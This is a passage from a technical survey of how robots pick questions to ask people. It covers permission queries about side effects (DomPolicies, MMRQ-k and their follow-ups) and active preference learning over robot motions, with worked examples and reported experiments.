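The DomPolicies algorithm finds the dominating policies and the relevant features together. It first plans as if nothing were locked and lists the unknown features that the plan changes. It then locks combinations of the listed features, smallest first, and plans again for each one. Whenever a new plan changes a feature that is not yet on the list, the algorithm adds it. For the example house, it solves five planning problems:

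| Features it locks | Best plan | Unknown features the plan changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move b1 and open d2 | b1, d2 |
| Carpet, b1 | Move b2 and open d2 | b2, d2 |
| Carpet, d2 | None exists | – |
| Carpet, b1, b2 | Walk around the boxes and open d2 | d2 |

Box b3 and door d3 never get onto the list, because the robot is free to change them in all five problems and doing so never helps. Forbidding something that the best plan does not do cannot make another plan better, so b3 and d3 cannot affect the best plan under any set of permissions. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument to prove that DomPolicies finds every dominating policy.

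The four relevant features have 16 subsets, and DomPolicies skips 11 of them. It skips a set of locks if a plan it already found for some of those locks changes nothing in the whole set. Seven of the skipped sets leave the carpet unlocked, so crossing it is still the best plan. Another locks the carpet and b2, but the best plan with the carpet locked moves b1, so the lock on b2 makes no difference. The last three contain both the carpet and d2, which together block every route.

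In the worst case, DomPolicies has to solve all $2^m$ planning problems, where $m$ is the number of relevant features. The actual number depends on the layout. Zhang and colleagues describe a layout with *n* carpets in which the robot needs only *n* + 1 plans. Each route but one crosses a different carpet. The robot locks the carpet on the fastest route, then also the one on the next fastest, and so on until it reaches the route without a carpet. It also needs only *n* + 1 plans if the fastest route crosses all the carpets and the alternative crosses none, because locking any one carpet rules out the fastest route.

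In another of their layouts, with three carpets, DomPolicies has to plan for half of all subsets, which is only four plans. With ten carpets, half of the subsets would be 512, compared with 11 for the layouts above. The worst case is when the carpets lie one after another along a single route and each has its own detour. Every combination of locks then leads to a different plan, so ten carpets need 1,024 plans.

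### Choosing one question

MMRQ-*k* applies minimax regret, the criterion of smallest worst-case loss, to questions instead of policies. Let $q$ be the set of features in the question and $c$ the set of features the person would allow the robot to change. After the reply, the robot can change only the features in both sets, and $u(q,c)$ is the value of its best plan. The maximum regret of $q$ is the most the robot could lose by asking $q$ instead of another question about *k* features.

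Comparing every question with every other question under every pattern of permissions would take too long. Zhang and colleagues show that the robot only has to consider dominating policies that change at most *k* unknown features. An imaginary opponent picks one of these policies, $\pi'$, and supposes that the person allows exactly the features it changes, $\Phi(\pi')$, and no others. The maximum regret is then

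$$MR(q)=\max_{\pi'}\ \bigl(V^{\pi'}-u(q,\Phi(\pi'))\bigr),$$

where $V^{\pi'}$ is the value of $\pi'$. The policy that produces the largest gap is the adversarial policy for the question. Since DomPolicies has already found the best plan for every pattern of permissions, the robot can look up both values without planning again.

MMRQ-*k* starts from a safe plan and tries to improve on it. Suppose the example house also has a long way round that changes nothing and takes 12 minutes. Crossing the carpet takes 4 minutes, moving b1 and opening d2 takes 6, moving b2 and opening d2 takes 7, and opening d2 alone takes 8. With *k* = 2, the robot can choose between six pairs of relevant features. It needs to score only three of them:

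| Question | In the worst case, the person allows | Best time after this question | Best time after the right question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and d2 | b1 and d2 | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Carpet and b1 | b1 and d2 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| b1 and d2 | Carpet | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |

The robot therefore asks about the carpet and d2. It can ignore b2 because the carpet, b1 and d2 form a sufficient feature set. For every pair drawn from such a set, the adversarial policy changes only features within the set. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best question from a sufficient feature set is also the best overall.

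To find such a set, MMRQ-*k* starts with the features of one question and adds whatever the adversarial policy for that question changes. It then scores the new questions it can form from the larger set, and repeats until no unscored questions remain. In the example, it could start with the carpet and d2. The adversarial policy for that pair changes b1, so the algorithm adds b1. The two new pairs this creates add nothing more.

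Query dominance lets the robot discard some questions without scoring them. Suppose it has found that asking about b1 and d2 has a maximum regret of 8 minutes because that question leaves out the carpet. Any other pair that leaves out the carpet must also have a maximum regret of at least 8 minutes. In general, one question dominates another if it includes every feature of its own adversarial policy that the other question includes.

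How much these shortcuts help depends on the layout. In the layout where each route crosses a different carpet, the best two-feature question is about the carpets on the two fastest routes, and the robot can find it by considering only the three fastest routes. In another layout described by Zhang and colleagues, every relevant feature is in the sufficient set, so the robot has to score every pair.

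### Planning costs and search costs

DomPolicies first plans for up to $2^m$ sets of locks. MMRQ-*k* then searches for a question to ask, scoring up to $m$-choose-$k$ candidates. Sufficient feature sets and query dominance reduce the computation needed for the search, but not for the planning.

For a fixed *k*, the computation needed for planning grows much faster, as the earlier table of questions and patterns of permission shows. In a later test by Mechergui and Sreedharan, MMRQ-*k* did not solve any problem within 30 minutes because it spent most of its time computing dominating policies.

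Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the amount of planning. The robot could skip policies that change more than *k* unknown features, since it could never get permission for all of them with one question. If all the boxes have the same status, it could ask about one and ignore the rest. It could also use approximate plans when it searches for a question. This makes the question less useful but does not make the robot less safe, because the robot separately computes the plan it will follow, under the strict rule about unknown features.

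More detailed permissions make the problem harder. A person might let the robot open a door only if it closes the door before it finishes. The robot has to distinguish between "may I leave it open?" and "may I open it if I close it afterwards?" In the worst case, the number of combinations to plan for depends on the number of states.

### How well the questions worked

Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-*k* in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot started in one corner and had to reach a switch in the opposite one, moving only north, east or north-east. Carpeted squares had a cost of 0 and all others had a random cost between 0 and 1, so the robot usually had a reason to ask permission to cross the carpets. The left column and the top row never had carpets, which guaranteed a safe route.

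Zhang and colleagues compared MMRQ-*k* with an exhaustive search that also started from the relevant features but scored every question. Both always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, but MMRQ-*k* was much faster. They report the running times only in a chart, which has a scale that goes up to about a minute and includes the exhaustive search only for questions about one, two or three carpets. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a shorter paper on the same work, states that the exhaustive search quickly becomes intractable as *k* grows.

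The strongest competitor was Chain of Adversaries, a heuristic adapted from earlier work by Viappiani and Boutilier. It starts with an empty question, finds the policy that an opponent would choose against it, and adds the features that this policy changes. It repeats these steps until the question is full or stops growing. Chain of Adversaries is faster than MMRQ-*k*, but it can fill the question with the wrong features.

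For example, suppose the fastest route takes 10 minutes and crosses carpets 1 and 2. Another takes 11 minutes and crosses only carpet 3, a third takes 12 minutes and crosses only carpet 1, and the route without carpets takes 30. Chain of Adversaries asks about carpets 1 and 2, because the fastest route saves the most time. If the person allows only carpet 3, the robot takes 30 minutes when it could have taken 11. If it had asked about carpets 1 and 3 instead, it would have taken at most 2 minutes longer than the fastest route the person allows.

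Zhang and colleagues compared the questions by maximum regret, scaled from 0 for the best possible question to 1 for a useless one. Chain of Adversaries often found the best question when *k* was small but did worse as *k* increased. When *k* was close to the number of unknown features, every method did well because there was little left to choose. The advantage of MMRQ-*k* was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four of them. Random questions were much worse than those from either method.

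Minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely the person is to say yes, so Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret, assuming that the person allowed each carpet with the same probability. MMRQ-*k* did better than Chain of Adversaries when this probability was neither very low nor very high. When permission was very unlikely, the choice of question hardly mattered, and when it was almost certain, the two algorithms did equally well.

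The results are good evidence that MMRQ-*k* is practical when few features are relevant. The test required at most 1,024 plans for ten carpets on a small grid, so it is weak evidence about houses with dozens of relevant objects. MMRQ-*k*'s advantage over Chain of Adversaries is also largest when many features are relevant, which is when planning takes longest.

### When the robot knows no safe plan

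MMRQ-*k* works only if the robot already has a safe plan to improve on. In their 2020 sequel, Zhang and colleagues consider a robot that has none, because every plan it knows changes something it has no permission to change. The robot tries to find out whether a safe plan exists, using as few questions as possible on average. It asks about one feature at a time and starts with a probability that the person will allow each change. These probabilities are an assumption about what the person wants, and the robot still treats every reply as true.

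The robot again uses DomPolicies to list the plans that could matter. Each locked feature rules out every plan that changes it, so the robot can prove that no safe plan exists by finding at least one locked feature in each plan. To prove that a safe plan exists, it uses irreducible infeasible sets. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines such a set in optimisation as a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, but can be if any one is removed. Here, it is a group of features that would block every plan if all of them were locked, but would no longer do so if any one were unlocked.

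In the sequel's version of the example house, the robot cannot walk around the boxes. It can cross the carpet, move b1 and open d2, or move b2 and open d2. One blocking set consists of the carpet and d2. If both are locked, all three plans are impossible. The other blocking set consists of the carpet, b1 and b2. The robot has a safe plan once it knows of a free feature in each blocking set. Permission to cross the carpet is enough, because the carpet is in both.

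Finding a safe plan and proving that none exists are therefore both set cover problems, in which the aim is to cover a collection of sets with as few choices as possible. The robot chooses which feature to ask about, but the person's reply determines which of the two collections the feature helps to cover, whereas in ordinary set cover the program can pick any element.

The simpler of the sequel's two rules, the set-cover heuristic, asks about the feature with the highest expected progress on both problems. For a feature $\varphi$ that the person allows with probability $p_\varphi$, the score is

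$$h(\varphi)=p_\varphi\,\frac{B_\varphi}{B}+(1-p_\varphi)\,\frac{N_\varphi}{N},$$

where $B$ is the number of blocking sets not yet covered and $B_\varphi$ the number of those that contain $\varphi$. Likewise, $N$ is the number of plans the robot has not ruled out and $N_\varphi$ the number of those that change $\varphi$.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two plans that share one feature. For example, both plans might cross a carpet, and then one opens a door while the other moves a box. The person allows the carpet with probability 0.5 and the door and the box with probability 0.6 each. The carpet alone is one blocking set, and the door and the box together are another. The carpet scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while the door and the box each score 0.5, so the robot asks about the carpet first. It then needs 1.7 questions on average, the fewest possible. A robot that focuses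 on the plan most likely to be safe asks about the door or the box first and needs 2.24 on average.

The set-cover heuristic can still choose badly. If the person allows the carpet with probability 0.9 but the door and the box with probability only 0.1 each, it asks about the carpet first and needs 2.71 questions on average. It is better to start with the door and the box, because the person will probably forbid both, which rules out both plans. The second rule, the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic, does this and needs 2.09 questions on average.

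It takes into account the probability that a safe plan exists, $P_{\text{safe}}$, and estimates how many questions remain as

$$\frac{P_{\text{safe}}\,B}{\max_\varphi p_\varphi B_\varphi}+\frac{(1-P_{\text{safe}})\,N}{\max_\varphi (1-p_\varphi)N_\varphi}.$$

Each fraction divides the number of sets the robot expects it will need to cover by the largest number it can expect to cover with one question. The robot calculates this estimate for a yes and a no to each possible question, weights the two estimates by the probabilities of those answers, and asks the question with the lowest result.

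The formula that Zhang and colleagues give for finding the blocking sets misses some of them, because it selects only sets that share exactly one feature with every plan. If one plan crosses carpets 1 and 2, another crosses 2 and 3, and a third crosses 1 and 3, locking any two carpets blocks all three plans, but no set of carpets shares exactly one with each plan. A program that followed the formula literally would find no blocking sets here and could wrongly report that the robot had a safe plan. Solving the LP before acting would catch this mistake.

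### Results for the sequel

Zhang and colleagues compared both heuristics with an optimal method on a 6 × 6 grid with five random walls and 10 to 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each setting. The optimal method considers every possible state of the robot's knowledge, in which each relevant carpet is free, locked or unknown. With 14 carpets, there are up to 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 such states, and the optimal method took 41.41 seconds per question.

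With either heuristic, the robot asked nearly as few questions as with the optimal method and took much less time. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closer to the optimum than the set-cover heuristic and took only slightly longer. Both still performed well when the researchers varied how likely the person was to allow each carpet. Simpler rules performed comparably only when permission was very likely or very unlikely, since the robot can then concentrate on one of the two set cover problems.

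A larger test used a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls. Finding every dominating policy could take too long, so the robot spent at most five seconds computing plans and blocking sets and chose its question from what it had found. It then used the LP to check whether it had a safe plan. The optimal method was too slow for this grid, so the test compared the other methods with an imaginary robot that already knew every answer and asked only the questions needed for a proof. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest.

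This last result suggests that a robot can ask good questions without a complete list of dominating policies. It doesn't show that MMRQ-*k* would work as well with a partial list, because the two methods choose questions for different purposes. But a robot could use both, first the sequel's method to find a safe plan and then MMRQ-*k* to improve it. In both sets of experiments, a program answered the questions and never made a mistake.

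### Side effects the robot cannot avoid or foresee

The strict rule about permissions also has a drawback. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) object that a robot following the 2020 method stops working if it cannot avoid a forbidden side effect. A person might prefer it to carry on and do as little damage as possible. In their example, pushing a box around a rug would take a robot ten times as long as pushing it across, and the owner might rather accept some dirt. Unlike the bounds on rewards in the previous section, a yes-or-no permission does not allow this kind of compromise.

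Their other objection is that the robot must know in advance which side effects are possible. It can ask about the carpet only if its model includes the fact that crossing the carpet makes it dirty. Otherwise, the robot treats the crossing as harmless and would not ask about it under either MMRQ-*k* or the sequel's method. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead have the robot learn a penalty for side effects from feedback, including corrections and demonstrations. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends this idea by having the robot choose both which states to ask about and which form of feedback to request, taking into account the burden each form places on the person.

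## Asking which of two robot motions is better

Many preferences about movement are matters of degree. A person may want a robot arm to clear the table quickly but keep well away from the glasses. A robot can use active preference learning to find out how much speed the person would give up for more distance. It shows the person two motions, asks which is better, and uses the answer to choose the next pair.

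Most of these methods describe the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(\xi)=\sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a motion, $\Phi_i(\xi)$ measures one feature of it, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles, and the weight $w_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature. Designers choose the features in advance, so the robot only has to learn the weights. In the carpet example, the first feature could be the discounted reward for turning off the switch, which is 8.1 across the carpet and 7.29 through the passage. The second could be the discounted time spent on the carpet, which is 0.9 across the carpet and 0 through the passage. With weights of 1 and −*c*, each motion has the same reward as before.

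To interpret a reply, the robot uses the logit answer model, which can also include a number $\beta$ for how reliable the person is:

$$P(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(\text{A})-R(\text{B}))}}.$$

The person picks at random if $\beta$ is 0 and almost always picks the better motion if $\beta$ is very large. A value of 1 gives the formula from the first section.

Every method in this section relies on an answer model of this kind, so each one uses a model of the person, but none models the person's beliefs about the task.

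### Learning from an uncertain answer

The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible set of weights $w$. After the reply $q$ to a question $Q$, it updates this belief with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w\mid Q,q)\propto P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(w).$$

In practice, the robot works with a sample of possible weights. Suppose it considers four values of *c* equally likely, $\beta$ is 1, and the person says the passage is better.

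| *c* | Better route | Chance of picking the passage | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carpet | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| 0.6 | Carpet | 43% | 25% | 19% |
| 1.5 | Passage | 63% | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | Passage | 87% | 25% | 39% |

The robot multiplies each belief by the chance of the reply and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probability that the passage is better rises from 50% to 67%, and a second identical reply would raise it to 80%. A robot that treated the reply as certainly correct would rule out the first two values immediately and could not restore them if the person had made a mistake.

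This update needs no planning, because it uses only the features of the two motions the robot showed. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) samples weights with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that spends more time at more probable weights.

They also let people answer "about equal". Their answer model then includes the smallest difference a person can notice, $\delta$:

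$$P(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+R(\text{B})-R(\text{A})}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\text{A})\,P(\text{B}).$$

If $\delta$ is 1 and the two motions are equally good, the person calls them equal 46% of the time and picks each one 27% of the time. If motion A is instead better by 3, the person picks A 88% of the time and calls the motions equal 10% of the time.

A comparison between two motions provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. To single out one of 1,000 equally likely sets of weights, the robot needs at least ten perfect answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* therefore starts with demonstrations, in which the person guides the robot through the task. The initial belief is

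$$b^0(w)\propto e^{\,\beta^D\, w\cdot\sum\Phi(\xi^D)}\,P(w),$$

where the sum covers the demonstrated motions $\xi^D$ and $\beta^D$ is how closely the robot expects them to match what the person wants. The paper includes a proof that collecting demonstrations before asking questions is the most efficient order. But demonstrations can mislead. Research on self-driving cars suggests that people want a car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, and a robot arm with many joints is hard to guide at all.

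### Choosing the pair

Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), choose questions by volume removal. Before it rescales the belief, the robot has multiplied each probability by the chance of the reply, so the total has fallen below 1. The amount lost is the volume removed. If $\bar p(q)$ is the average chance of reply $q$ over the belief, the expected loss is

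$$1-\sum_q \bar p(q)^2.$$

For two motions, the volume removal score is highest when the robot expects each reply half the time. This may be because people with different preferences might give different answers, which would make the question useful, or because everyone would be guessing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical motions always gets the highest possible score. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the numerical search usually gets stuck on some other pair. Even then, the questions can be very hard. If a person might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method may ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

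Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead:

$$I(Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\,H(q\mid w,Q).$$

$H$ is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the reply. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which is the person's own uncertainty about how to reply. A good question has a reply that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

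The difference between the two rules is clear from the carpet example. The scores below use the four values of *c* before any reply.

| Pair of motions | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| One trip over the carpet or one through the passage | 0.493 | 0.14 bits |
| Five trips over the carpet or five through the passage | 0.497 | 0.70 bits |
| Two identical trips | 0.500 | 0 bits |

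Over five trips, the difference between the routes is five times as large, so the answer model predicts far fewer mistakes. Volume removal gives the three questions nearly the same score and ranks the useless one first.

Both rules need about the same amount of computation. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs of random motions in advance for their experiments and chose the best pair for each question. With 100 sampled weights, each question requires computing 50 million answer probabilities but, unlike MMRQ-*k*, no planning.

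Both rules are also greedy. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if the robot chooses questions from a finite list and sampling errors are negligible, a greedily chosen set about three times as large as the best possible set provides at least 95% as much information.

As with the midpoint questions about rewards, though, a reply can tell the robot more about the weights without improving its plan. Wilde, Kulić and Smith address this in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020). Their robot looks for two plausible sets of weights for which confusing one with the other would be most costly, and shows the person the best motion for each. In the carpet example, it could choose *c* = 0 and *c* = 3, for which the wrong route loses 0.81 or 1.89. The pair *c* = 1.5 and *c* = 3 scores 0 because both lead to the same route. (Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio of costs instead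 of a difference.)

This rule, like the greedy policy queries described earlier, offers the person motions that the robot might use. It also means that the robot must again plan motions to choose a question. With 100 sampled weights, it has to find 100 optimal motions and compare 4,950 pairs of weights. The robot doesn't have to predict the person's reply to choose a question, but it still needs the answer model in order to learn from that reply.

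### Knowing when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost $c(Q)$, which could represent the time it takes to answer or how hard the motions are to compare. The robot picks the question with the largest $I(Q)-c(Q)$ and stops asking when this value is negative for every question. If $c(Q)$ is 0.2 bits for every question, the robot would ask about five trips but not about one.

The simulations used a cost that favours pairs of motions differing mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. The general level of the cost was set with 100 simulated people, and the stopping rule was tested on another 100. The robot stopped asking questions close to the point where total information gained minus total cost was highest.

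They claim that this rule is optimal, but their proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. A real robot can choose its second question after hearing the first reply, and then the rule may make it stop too soon. Suppose one question provides 1 bit at a cost of 1.1, and two versions of a follow-up question each provide 0.5 bits on their own at a cost of 0.6. Each question's cost exceeds the information it provides, so the robot stops. But if the first reply reveals which version of the follow-up to use, and that version provides a full bit, the robot could have gained 2 bits at a cost of 1.7.

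The costs also have to be in bits, which are hard to compare with a person's time. Perrault and Boutilier's heating controller avoids this problem by measuring both a question's value and cost in dollars.

### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with people. Fifteen participants compared motions of a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 compared motions of a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. In each experiment, a participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question.

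After each question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three experiments, and the differences were statistically significant. They also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. At the end of these two experiments, the robot produced a motion for each rule, based on what it had learned with that rule. Participants compared the motions and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

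This is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal for real people, even though the groups were small. It is less clear that information gain's questions are easier than random ones, because the user study did not include random questions. In the simulations, the simulated people made far fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. The participants in the user study ranked the features by importance before they began, which may have made their answers more consistent than usual.

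The benefit for learning was clearer in simulation, where the robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, each tested with 100 random sets of weights. This held whether or not the simulated people could answer "about equal". However, they answered according to the same model that the robot used, which is the most favourable case.

### Asking several questions at once

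A robot that uses the latest reply to choose each question has to update its belief and score the candidate questions again while the person waits. In a batch method, the robot chooses several questions at once, collects the replies, and then updates its belief once. With 500,000 candidate questions and 100 sampled weights, choosing ten questions one by one means computing 500 million answer probabilities. Choosing a batch of ten means computing only 50 million, plus some work to find a good combination. The person can then answer all ten without waiting, which addresses a complaint that Biyik, Anari and Sadigh report in their work on batches.

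But the robot can no longer use the first reply to choose the second question. If it takes the ten questions with the highest scores, many may be almost the same. In the carpet example, the question about five trips provides 0.70 bits the first time. Asking it again adds only 0.23 bits, because the robot has already got most of the information that question can provide.

A good batch therefore needs variety. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, includes a batch method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour sets of dissimilar items. For two equally useful questions with similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing both is proportional to

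$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2.$$

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.19, while a pair with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.99. The robot can measure similarity by comparing the motions' features, so it doesn't have to work out every combination of replies, of which there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten questions.

Batches work with either rule because, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, the robot only needs to choose questions greedily and maintain a belief about the weights. The best batch size depends on how long the robot takes to compute, because a longer wait between single questions makes it more worthwhile to accept some less useful questions.

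### When the reward is a neural network

A weighted sum can't describe every preference. Someone might dislike a fast-moving arm only when it is close to them, which depends on speed and distance together. Designers can add a feature for such a combination if they think of it. Otherwise, the robot can represent the reward with a neural network, which learns useful combinations itself but has thousands of unknown parameters instead of a few weights.

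Updating the belief is then the step that takes the most computation. A common approach is to train several networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but the robot has to retrain all of them as replies come in. Two other approaches are the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the best network found, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples with a long random walk. To save time, programs often apply MCMC only to the last layer of the network.

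Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the number of unknowns. Their network has two hidden layers of 64 units each. If it takes 17 measurements as input, it has 5,377 parameters, and a table of how the uncertainties in these parameters are related would have almost 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik assume that the useful settings lie close to a much smaller space:

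$$\theta = Az+\theta_*.$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the network's parameters, $\theta_*$ is a starting point, and $z$ contains 200 numbers. The matrix $A$ translates a change in $z$ into a change in the network. To find $A$, the program trains the network on eight answered questions, saves 200 snapshots during training, and extracts the main directions in which the parameters moved. The table of uncertainties for $z$ has only 40,000 entries.

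The program updates its belief about $z$ with an extended Kalman filter (EKF), a method that engineers also use to track moving objects. The filter stores an average estimate $\mu$ and a table of uncertainties $\Sigma$. After each reply, it computes

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu+K(y-\hat y),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-KSK^{\top},$$

where $y$ is the reply, written as 1 or 0, $\hat y$ is the probability that the answer model gave to a reply of 1, and $S$ is the uncertainty of that prediction. The gain $K$ determines how much the surprise changes the estimate. To calculate it, the filter treats the curved logit formula as a straight line near the current estimate.

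Suppose *c* is the only unknown, the robot's estimate of it is 1.5 with a variance of 1, and the person chooses the passage. This answer counts as 0, and the probability of crossing under the answer model was 0.37, so the surprise is 0 − 0.37. Near *c* = 1.5, this probability falls by 0.21 for each unit increase in *c*. With Zhou and Biyik's noise setting of 0.07, $S$ is 0.21² + 0.07 = 0.114 and $K$ is −0.21/0.114 = −1.84. The estimate rises to 1.5 + 1.84 × 0.37 = 2.18, and the variance falls to 0.61.

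The filter is fast because it uses only the latest reply. The other methods retrain on all previous replies, because a network that learns only from new replies may forget the old ones. Zhou and Biyik measured the total time for 60 questions on a computer with eight graphics processors, averaged over 12 simulated control tasks. The last column is the total time with information gain divided by 60.

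| Method | Random questions | Questions chosen by information gain | Time per chosen question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKF in a subspace | 9.9 minutes | 12.1 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Laplace approximation | 354.1 minutes | 354.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| MCMC on the last layer | 571.5 minutes | 780.2 minutes | 13 minutes |

An ensemble of five networks took roughly five times as long as the EKF, or about a minute per question. With the Laplace approximation, the robot spent nearly all of its time updating the belief and almost none choosing questions. Asking questions in batches would help most with this method, because the robot could update once for many replies.

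Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that this comparison favours the EKF, because the filter makes one update per reply while the other methods train on all the data until they reach a good solution. The results therefore show that the filter is fast enough to use between questions, but not that the other methods have to be so slow.

The EKF's reward models predicted the simulated replies significantly better than those from the ensemble and the Laplace approximation, and about as well as those from MCMC. Choosing questions carefully rather than at random made a large difference for the ensemble but did not significantly improve the EKF's results. How the robot learns from replies may therefore matter more than how it chooses questions.

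It is also unclear how much the better predictions improve the robots' behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots with the learned rewards, all the methods that select their questions led to similar performance, as good as or slightly worse than training with the true rewards. The questions were answered by a program that made mistakes in about 5 to 15% of its replies. None of the methods did well on replies from a crowd of real people, whose preferences differed from one another. The EKF's belief has a single peak, so it is designed to learn the preferences of one person.

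### When the robot has to try a motion first

In the methods described so far, the features of a motion are known before the robot shows it. They cannot be known in advance for a device such as an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps a person walk, because its effect on effort or comfort depends on the wearer. The device has to try a setting and measure the result, so each question can take minutes instead of seconds.

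In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) have the robot learn two models together. A forward model predicts what a setting will do to the person, and a reward model estimates how much the person values the result. The reward model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar results have similar rewards but doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum. At each step, the person tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one, so every trial after the first produces an answer.

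The usual information-gain rule may choose a setting because its predicted result would make a useful comparison, but the prediction could be wrong. Park and Collins's alternative, Boundary Lookahead, first selects 32 target settings for which the robot is uncertain whether the person would prefer them to the current one. For each of a short list of possible trials, it simulates both replies, updates both models, and calculates how much uncertainty about the 32 targets would remain. It then chooses the trial expected to reduce this uncertainty the most. A trial can score well because the reply would be informative or because the trial would improve the robot's predictions for later questions.

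Park and Collins tested this on 30 simulated people, with settings that affected eight outcomes. They counted how many questions the robot needed before it correctly predicted the better option in 90% of test comparisons. For the last two columns, they assumed two minutes per trial and timed the selection on an ordinary processor.

| How the robot chooses | Questions | Time for the person | Computing time per question |
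|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours | – |
| Information gain (mutual information) | 563 | 18.8 hours | 0.78 seconds |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours | 1.15 seconds |

Boundary Lookahead takes about eight minutes in total to choose its questions, less than a minute longer than information gain, and saves the person five hours. When each question takes this long to answer, a selection method that needs more computation is easily worth using.

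Even so, nearly 14 hours of trials is too much for most people. The total is so high partly because the test included many pairs in which the two options were almost equally good. When the test included only pairs with a moderate or large difference, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions, or 100 minutes. A robot that only has to avoid clearly worse settings may therefore need far fewer questions.

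Information gain needed fewer questions than random selection when the task had few outcomes, but more at the largest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins think information gain wastes questions on regions where the robot has little data and its guesses differ widely. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage at every number of outcomes tested.

In these tests, a weighted sum never reached the 10% target, however many questions the robot asked, because the simulated preferences were too complex for it to represent. Leaving out an outcome that the person cared about also increased the errors sharply, and better questions cannot make up for that omission. Including irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm.

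After 1,000 questions, Boundary Lookahead and information gain led to similarly good final settings when the robot could choose freely. Boundary Lookahead did better when Park and Collins restricted some of the controls, as a different device or a safety rule might. All these results come from simulated people, and the selection method was given the noise level of their judgements. With a real person, the robot would have to estimate the noise too. A later section covers what happens when the robot's answer model is wrong.

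### Changing the scene and predicting attention

A robot can also run out of useful questions because its surroundings offer no choice on which people with different preferences would disagree. In the carpet example, a person with *c* = 1.5 and a person with *c* = 3 both prefer the passage, and the robot can't show them a choice in the present house that would separate them. The difference between them could matter if the robot later works in a house with a much longer passage.

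CRED, short for Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design, lets the robot ask about imagined surroundings. It samples possible weights from the belief and plans the best motion for each. It also changes the imagined environment to find a scene in which these motions differ in a useful way. For example, it could imagine a passage that is three steps longer than the carpet route, instead of one step longer. The passage is then worth 5.90. Crossing the carpet is worth 6.75 to the first person and 5.40 to the second, so they now prefer different routes.

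Considering many layouts requires more planning. If the robot considers 100 layouts and 20 sets of weights, it has to solve 2,000 planning problems before it can compare the motions. A fixed list of motions avoids this kind of computation. The person also has to judge a scene they can't see in front of them, and may imagine it differently from how the robot models it.

The person may also miss some of the differences between two motions, whereas a standard answer model assumes that they take every feature into account. Suppose someone watches a video of the two routes and chooses the carpet because it is faster, without noticing the dirt. With the four values of *c* from before, the robot's belief that crossing is better rises from 50% to 72%, although the reply contains no information about the carpet.

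The attention model in *Asking Smarter Questions* addresses this problem. In a simple version, the robot could assume a 50% chance that the person noticed the carpet and a 50% chance that they compared only the times. The same reply would then raise its belief to just 58%. Such a model also helps the robot choose a question. To learn about the carpet, it can show two motions that take equally long, so that the dirt is the most obvious difference between them.

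## Using what the person believes about the task: expectation alignment against MMRQ-k

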